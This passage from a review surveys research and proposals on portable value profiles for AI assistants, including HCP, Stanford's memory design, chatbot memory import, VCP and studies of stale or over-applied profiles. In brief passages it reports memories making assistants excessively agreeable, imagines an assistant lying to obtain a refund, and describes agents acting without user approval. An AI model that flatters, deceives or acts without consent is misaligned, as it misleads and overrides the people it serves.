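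Models also differ in how well they use the same description. Liu, Wu and colleagues gave the same full profiles to three models and asked nine kinds of question, each with four options. Qwen3-8B averaged 44.6%, GPT-5-mini 52.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 56.8%. Some of that gap comes from differences in general ability. But shortening the profiles, with instructions tuned separately for each model, also affected the models differently. On professional emails, it raised DeepSeek's score by 12.5 points and slightly lowered the other two models' scores.

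In tests on factual questions, *Rosetta Memory* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that different models wrote different notes from the same material, and that reworded versions of the same notes led to different answers. The paper uses two additional models to rewrite the notes to suit the model that wrote them and the model that will use them. If descriptions of values need similar rewriting, a written profile is less universal than its advocates suggest, although a receiving system could still do the rewriting without access to the source model.

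Measures of agreement between readers are easy to misread. *When Do LLM Personas Support Visualization Design?* offers a good example.

In that 2026 study, three GPT models ranked 12 chart types for the same set of personas. They agreed on the top choice in all nine combinations of persona group and task, but agreed less on the full rankings. Models given no persona picked the same top chart in eight of nine cases, so the agreement mostly reflected what the models would recommend to anyone.

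*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) had language models judge which of two answers a given persona would prefer. The models agreed with each other 78% of the time, but Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.39 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Judges with the same overall leanings would therefore have agreed about 64% of the time without considering the particular case.

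Human readers are also an unreliable standard. *Whose Values?* (2025) found that people agree little about which values a social media post expresses, and that an off-the-shelf model agreed with people even less than they did with one another. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026), models identified people's values from ethnographic interviews. The two most consistent models varied less across differently worded prompts than experts varied among themselves, which the study interprets as overconfidence. A profile from such a model may present as fact something experts would dispute.

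### Real people, and acting on their behalf

*AI and My Values* (2026) compared a model's ratings of participants on 19 basic values, based on their casual chats, with the participants' own survey ratings. Both used a six-point scale. The two ratings were identical 30.1% of the time and within one point 63.6% of the time, compared with 17% and 44% for ratings picked at random.

The model sometimes treated silence about a topic as a sign that the person didn't care about it. One participant saw such a rating, with an explanation that they didn't think about the topic, and decided that this was "really true". The researchers saw a risk that the participant had given up their own view because the explanation was fluent. Letting people check their profiles is a weaker safeguard if they tend to accept what they read.

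A profile can also be accurate for one system and wrong for another because the person behaves differently with each. In *Words or Deeds?* (2026), users played games with AI agents that had different personalities, and how often the users cooperated and kept their word depended on the agent. The study advises against reusing one user profile across agents. A record that someone "keeps agreements" may be true with a polite assistant but not with a pushy one.

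In nearly all of these tests, a reader predicts a choice or a rating. Many of the tests use invented people or, like the test of transfer between tasks, stand-ins for the same person. None follows an assistant that uses a profile to act for someone over months. Such an assistant would produce its own options instead of choosing between two that a researcher supplied. If it searches hard for the option that best fits a description, it can end up with one that seems to fit only because of errors that rarely matter in a choice between two.

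Suppose a profile describes someone as ambitious at work and devoted to their family. One model could use it to predict which of two articles the person will open. But an assistant that manages the person's calendar has to decide each week how to divide their evenings between work and family, and the profile doesn't contain the answer. If the assistant fills the evenings with work, the person's later choices will partly reflect that schedule, and a profile updated from those choices may describe someone who prefers work.

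## Proposals for value profiles that people carry between AI systems

Most proposals for portable profiles are about who stores the description of a person and who may read it. An assistant that has learned that someone is ambitious at work and devoted to their family usually keeps this information on its provider's servers, so the person has to start again when they change providers. Several research groups and companies now offer ways to transfer the description, but they have published much less about what the next assistant does with it.

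### The Human Context Protocol

Shah, South and colleagues (2025), in *Robust AI Personalization Controls*, propose the Human Context Protocol (HCP), which would keep a person's preferences in a layer separate from any AI service. They made the same case in *Robust AI Personalization Will Require a Human Context Protocol*, an ICML 2026 position paper. They argue that providers now infer what people want from their behaviour, and that each provider keeps its own inferences. HCP would replace these inferences with direct statements in ordinary language, such as "I take the stairs for the exercise". The person would decide which parts each service may read (scoped access) and could withdraw that permission (revocation).

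The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which is developing HCP with the Consumer Reports Innovation Lab, describes a server that sits between two kinds of software. On one side are AI services such as ChatGPT. On the other are memory managers, which store and retrieve information and can be as simple as a log of past conversations. The server works the same way whatever is on either side, and it gives the AI service three tools:

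- *Schema definition* lets the service find out how the preferences are organised.
- *Preference search* finds the preferences that bear on a task.
- *Preference update* changes or adds to them.

Suppose a travel assistant is booking a hotel for the person who takes the stairs. It searches the preferences, finds the sentence about exercise, and asks for a room on the third floor. If the person replies that they have hurt their knee, the assistant can record this with the update tool, and any other service with permission can find the new version. But an assistant that searches only for "hotel preferences" may miss the sentence about exercise.

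A working prototype exists, and the Stanford lab plans a reference implementation and a few use cases. Loyal Agents, the joint initiative with Consumer Reports, has published an open-source demonstration. It says research is still in progress on whether agents understand a person's preferences and act on them faithfully across contexts.

### Stanford's design for portable memory

The Global Memory Workshop, held at Stanford in March 2026 and organised with the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon's cloud division, produced a more detailed design. *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) describes a person's memory as a store of readable entries, each with a date, source, category and confidence level. When an application requests information, one component checks the application's permissions and another selects the entries it needs. A log records every access and change, so the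 person can see which services read which entries. The lab's wider *Portable Memory* initiative uses HCP to connect such stores to AI systems.

The workshop's design strictly separates what the person has declared from what a model has inferred, and lets the person see and correct the inferences. Otherwise, a few weeks of unusual behaviour could become a lasting description of who the person is.

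The workshop gives a sample profile for Alice, who is moving from one maths-learning service to another:

| Field | Entry (shortened) |
|---|---|
| Goal | Placement exam in 8 weeks |
| Mastery | Linear equations 0.92; word problems 0.48 |
| Learning preferences | Worked examples first; graphs help |
| Pacing | 25–30 minutes on weekdays |
| Last assessed | 2 February 2026; confidence high for mastery |

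Much of this should transfer well, because the new service can check it. A short quiz will show whether 0.92 meant something else on the old service's scale. The preference for worked examples is harder to check. Alice may always learn best that way, or she may have chosen worked examples because the exam is close. If the exam was the reason, the preference should lapse in April, but the profile doesn't record this because its separate fields for goals and preferences aren't linked.

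An entry with a date and a source can also be wrong. In the workshop's other sample, a child's vaccination record marked "confirmed" was last updated on 2 February 2026 but lists a flu vaccination on 12 October 2026.

The design also creates a conflict between privacy and transfer. Each application receives only the minimum it needs for its task, so the component that selects entries must predict which ones will matter. This is easy for a vaccination record but harder for a holiday plan. A holiday planner may receive a person's budget and favourite climates but not the entry about their discomfort in enclosed spaces, and then book a submarine tour.

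### What Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT can exchange

People can already move some of what one chatbot has stored about them to another, mostly by copying text. The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini update makes it easy to import memories* credits Anthropic with introducing the method while users were leaving ChatGPT over an OpenAI military contract.

Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes three steps:

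1. The person copies a prompt that Anthropic supplies and gives it to their old chatbot. The prompt asks for every stored memory and anything learned from past conversations, with the date of each entry if available and in the person's own words where possible. It covers instructions, personal details, projects and goals, tools, and preferences and corrections.
2. The old chatbot writes the list.
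3. The person pastes the list into Claude, which extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries. The person can review them.

To export, the person asks Claude to write out its memories word for word and copies the answer.

Two language models therefore filter the profile during the transfer. The old chatbot selects what counts as a memory, and Claude selects the key information from that. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work, because its memory focuses on work. For the person who is ambitious at work and devoted to their family, the ambition is more likely to transfer than the devotion.

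Google offers the same kind of import for its Gemini app, and also lets a person upload their whole chat history from another service as a ZIP file of up to 5 gigabytes (Google, *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*). Neither import is available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and Google may use the imported chats to train its models. Sanglaji (2026), announcing the feature for Google in *Make the switch*, gave the user's interests, a sibling's name and where the user grew up as examples of what Gemini would learn, and only the interests come close to a value.

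ChatGPT users can export their chats and other account data as a ZIP file, which can take up to seven days to arrive, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains how to view, correct and delete memories, but offers no way to import them from another service. It also says that the memory summary users can read may leave out details that ChatGPT uses, so copying the summary into another chatbot may not transfer everything ChatGPT had.

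A chat history is probably better than a list of memories for transferring values, because it keeps the person's own words and their context, while the list keeps only a model's interpretation of them. In the tests of AlignXplore+, the most capable reader model also predicted people's choices better from the raw history than from a summary on most benchmarks. However, handing over every conversation exposes private information that scoped access would withhold, and a long history contains many facts that are no longer true.

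### Sending a preference without the reason

The Value Context Protocol (VCP) is a smaller specification that, in its developers' words, "sends the what and keeps the why". The sample in its *Open protocol specification* describes a beginner learning the guitar who prefers hands-on practice. Three flags mark the person as short of time, short of money and restricted in how much noise they can make. The last line records that private reasons exist, without giving them.

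Sharing restrictions as flags, without the reasons for them, protects people's privacy. A music-teaching service doesn't need to know that someone lost their job or has a sick child at home. But an assistant helping the person choose an instrument may need to know why noise is restricted. If the reason is the neighbours, an electric guitar with headphones solves the problem, and the restriction no longer applies at an isolated cottage. If the person gets migraines, neither headphones nor isolation helps. The assistant can't tell which reason applies because the flag is the same in both cases.

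Such a flag is more like a cloned policy than a reward function, because it gives no guidance for a new situation. The assistant can partly fix this by asking a narrow question that the person can answer without explaining why, such as whether headphones would be enough.

VCP has strengths that some larger proposals lack. *What is VCP?* requires a system that infers something about a person to say so, show its confidence and accept corrections. Entries about passing states such as tiredness fade with time. The protocol can also record the current time, where the person is and who is with them. Its developers released software packages in September 2026, but the only evidence that different systems interpret the format alike comes from their own programme.

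In *Proposal*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, Toplugedik suggests sorting a profile into three parts: information the person has confirmed, observations an AI has proposed but the person has not yet approved, and context that matters only for the current task. For example, if a chatbot notices a strong interest in fibre-optic networks, it may propose an entry with a source and a confidence level, but it may not add the entry by itself.

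Other designs use a fixed vocabulary. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *What preference fields are in the profile?* describes HATPro, a traveller profile that covers matters such as accessibility needs, diet and hotel rooms. Two hotels that use the same fields are less likely to disagree about what a traveller wants than two models that read a paragraph of prose. The Universal Personalization Protocol from Contextually, a company that builds personalised AI, likewise specifies ten operations and a set of structured categories. A fixed vocabulary covers only the preferences its designers anticipated, so it may have no field for someone who can tolerate a glass lift but not a windowless one.

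### Six questions for each design

The theorems and experiments on transfer suggest six things to look for in a portable profile:

1. *Circumstances.* Does it record the situation in which the person showed a preference? Taking the stairs means one thing beside a slow lift and another beside a fast one.
2. *Stated or inferred.* Does it separate what the person said from what a model concluded?
3. *Ends or means.* Does it distinguish wanting exercise from wanting the stairs?
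4. *Interpretation.* Does it say what the source system assumed about how the person chooses?
5. *Asking.* Can the receiving system put a question to the person?
6. *Test.* Has anyone checked that the receiving system then acts as the person would want?

| Design | Circumstances | Stated or inferred | Ends or means | Interpretation | Asking | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Context Protocol | If the person describes them | Built on statements | If the person explains | Matters less, as the person states preferences directly | In chat; the update tool can save the answer | Research in progress |
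| Global Memory Workshop | Date, source, category | Strictly separate | Goals have their own field | Confidence only | The person can correct entries | Measures proposed |
| Anthropic's memory import | Date, if available | One list, in the person's words where possible | Goals are one category | No | In chat | None described |
| Google's chat-history import | In the conversations | The person's words, with the old chatbot's replies | If the person explained | Left to Gemini | In chat | None described |
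| Value Context Protocol | The present situation | Inferences labelled | Goals and limits, without reasons | Confidence only | Left to the application | Format only |
| Toplugedik's proposal | Source of each observation | Separate until approved | Long-term goals may be included | Confidence only | The person approves each observation | None described |

The designs are best at separating what a person stated from what a system inferred, and worst at recording how the system interpreted the person's behavior. A confidence score is a poor substitute for that record. The student who underestimates how long work takes is an example. If the source system assumes that the student's time estimates are accurate, each missed deadline raises its confidence score for the conclusion that the student doesn't care about deadlines. An entry such as "relaxed about deadlines; inferred from five projects;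 confidence high" would report the source and the confidence correctly but still be wrong about the student. If the entry also stated the assumption about time estimates, the next system could at least check it with the student.

Nobody has yet reported a test of the sixth kind for any of these designs. The workshop proposes measures of usefulness, oversharing, contradictions, ease of repair and resistance to attack, but leaves open which should come first. Companies do test memory within a single product. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's score for following preferences in OpenAI's own tests, using memories that ChatGPT had made, rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026.

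### What the proposals get right

The main aims of these designs are control, privacy and competition, so it would be unfair to judge them only as methods for transferring values. A profile can serve all three aims even if it is a mediocre model of the person. For example, someone who can read and delete what an assistant has recorded about their health is better off whether or not the record predicts their choices.

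There is also a strong competition argument for portable profiles. If a chatbot takes months to learn how someone works, that person has a reason to stay even when a rival is better. The workshop warns that clinics and schools could end up renting access to information about the people they serve. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, recommend that large platforms let authorised AI applications read a user's data with the user's permission, so that competitors can build on the same information. *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) goes further and describes a model in which the data stay with the person and applications run where the data are held.

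Direct statements also supply information that behaviour cannot. Years of watching the person in the old building could not show why they took the stairs. If they say "I take the stairs for the exercise", a system can apply that reason in any building.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much it helps to state a preference explicitly. It simulated users whose preferences changed after events in their lives. One user likes advice in the form of philosophical questions, then becomes a chief executive and prefers direct recommendations, but tells the assistant only about the new job. Two of the newest models did no better when given only the relevant conversations than when given the full six-month history. Adding one sentence that stated the change in preference raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points.

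In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), overall satisfaction rose from session to session with agents that kept notes on users' preferences. The same agent wrote and used the notes, so this supports remembering preferences in general more than it supports moving those memories to another system.

### What people leave out

People can state only the preferences that occur to them. Someone who hates lifts may never think to mention cable cars, and few people would write in a profile that they don't want an assistant to lie on their behalf. An assistant using such a profile would then find nothing in it against inventing a story to get a refund.

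*HabitusMem* (2026) points out that a new request rarely states all the preferences that bear on it, so requests can't be relied on to fill gaps in a profile. Its example is a user who has repeatedly rejected one brand of wine and now asks for a bottle without naming a brand. The record of the user's actions includes those rejections, but a profile made only of the user's own statements might not. This is a reason to keep inferences in the profile too, labeled as inferences.

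When people state their values, they also tend to leave out how much one matters relative to another. A person could try to say how many evenings with their family a promotion is worth, but most people have never had to decide, and a number made up for a form may be a less reliable guide than their behaviour.

The obvious remedy is for the assistant to ask the user, and a protocol can require this. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) requires an agent to ask before taking any action for which the user has set no privacy preference. In one demonstration without this rule, the platform's default settings counted as consent, and four of six actions went ahead without the user's approval. The existing protocols for connecting agents have no field for such preferences, so the researchers put them in a general-purpose one. A similar rule for values would require the assistant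 to ask whenever the profile doesn't cover a choice, but a language model can nearly always find a sentence in the profile that seems to cover it.

### Profiles that go out of date

Even a complete profile can become wrong within a few months if the person's preferences change. To find out how often events change what people want, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. About every two weeks, each participant described a new experience they had planned and rated, on a seven-point scale, six preferences it might affect. They rated the same six again at the next survey. Of the 470 events that took place and had full ratings, 17.5% were followed by a shift of at least three points in two to five of the six preferences.

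At that rate, someone who has six such experiences has about a 68% chance that at least one of them shifts a group of preferences, if the events are independent. Some of the shifts may be noise, since people don't always give the same rating twice, and some may reverse. The participants also chose preferences they expected the event to affect. Even so, the result suggests that people would need to update their profiles over time. Most events left most of the profile intact, so discarding an old profile would lose much information that is still accurate.

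The receiving system could detect changes in a person's preferences by itself, but current models do this poorly. Li and colleagues tested 25 models on 4,245 questions, each with five possible replies. The best model answered 52.8% of all questions correctly, and ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing. These scores exaggerate how often models fail in practice, because the researchers kept only questions that five models got wrong without the person's history. The more important result concerns questions where a preference had changed and one of the wrong replies suited the old preference. Every model chose that reply more often than it would have if its errors had been spread evenly across the wrong replies.

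Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, studied facts that a later event makes obsolete without anyone saying so. A user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day. Months later they mention a broken leg. The researchers then tested each of 400 such cases with three kinds of request:

| Request | Example | Best model, same fact | Best model, knock-on effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | "Does the user still cycle to work?" | 92% | 69% |
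| Request that assumes the old fact | A maintenance plan for the bike they ride daily | 30% | 14% |
| Ordinary request | A commuting plan for this week | 71% | 55% |

The third column covers cases where the later message updates the same fact, such as by giving a new address. The last column covers cases like the broken leg, where a change in one fact affects another. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, usually identified the old fact as out of date when asked, but then went along with a request that relied on it.

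The second row is a concern for anyone who imports a profile, because an imported profile is a list of assumptions. The new system didn't take part in the conversations behind it and often can't detect when an entry has stopped being true. A system can also find the newer information and still answer wrongly. When a request assumed the old fact, one of the memory systems that Chao and colleagues tested retrieved the newer evidence in 77.5% of cases, but its answer was still wrong in 99% of those.

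Models have improved since, although the tests differ too much to compare directly. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), the best system, based on GPT-5.5, relied on an expired preference in 25.7% of the relevant cases, and the worst did so in 51.4%.

Chao and colleagues built a prototype that checks its old entries whenever new information arrives, including entries on related subjects, and marks each as current, out of date or unknown. A portable profile could include these marks. With the same language model, GPT-4o-mini, the prototype raised overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%, but it was right on only 32% to 43% of the ordinary requests, where nothing in the wording points to the change.

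Overwriting old entries loses information that a receiving system could use. *HabitusMem* notes that once an entry is deleted, a system can't tell whether the person's preference changed or was merely withdrawn. *TransMem* (2026) therefore stores each change as a separate entry with the old preference, the new one, the reason and the date. If someone gave up short solo workouts for long outings after joining a hiking group, a system that has the reason on record can ask about short workouts again when the person leaves the group.

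Whether updates reach the receiving system depends on how the profile is transferred. OpenAI acknowledges in *Dreaming*, which introduced a new version of ChatGPT's memory in June 2026, that older saved memories tended to become outdated. The new version rewrites "You're going to Singapore in July" as a past trip once July is over. If the person copied their memories into another chatbot in June, the copy will still describe a future trip unless that chatbot also updates it. HCP avoids this problem in principle, because every service reads the same store.

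A shared store helps less with revocation. Withdrawing a service's access stops it from reading more, but the service may already hold inferences drawn from what it read. This can happen even within one product, since deleting a chat in ChatGPT does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it.

### Relying too much on a profile

An assistant can also use an accurate, up-to-date entry where it doesn't belong. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether memories from one part of a person's life wrongly affect answers about another, and whether memories make the assistant too ready to agree with the person. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* examined 13 models and found that profiles and retrieved memories led to more irrelevant personal references, a narrower range of suggestions and more excessive agreement.

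A narrower range of options also removes evidence that could correct the profile. Someone offered only thrillers will keep choosing thrillers, even if they would now prefer history.

Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (2026) reports on 550 real conversations and about 19,000 human judgements. The models considered two to three times as many facts about a user relevant as people did. People rated the personalised replies no better than generic ones, while language models acting as judges rated them highly. A company that checked an imported profile with an automated judge could therefore conclude that the import had worked even though its users saw no benefit.

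*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead starts from users' judgements. The researchers showed people replies that used memory in different ways, recorded which ones they preferred, and trained a reward model to score whether and how a memory should affect a reply. This comes closer to testing whether a system acts as the person would want, but it covers only single replies, which a person can judge on the spot. If an assistant declines three dinner invitations because of an old remark about ambition, its user may not find out for months.
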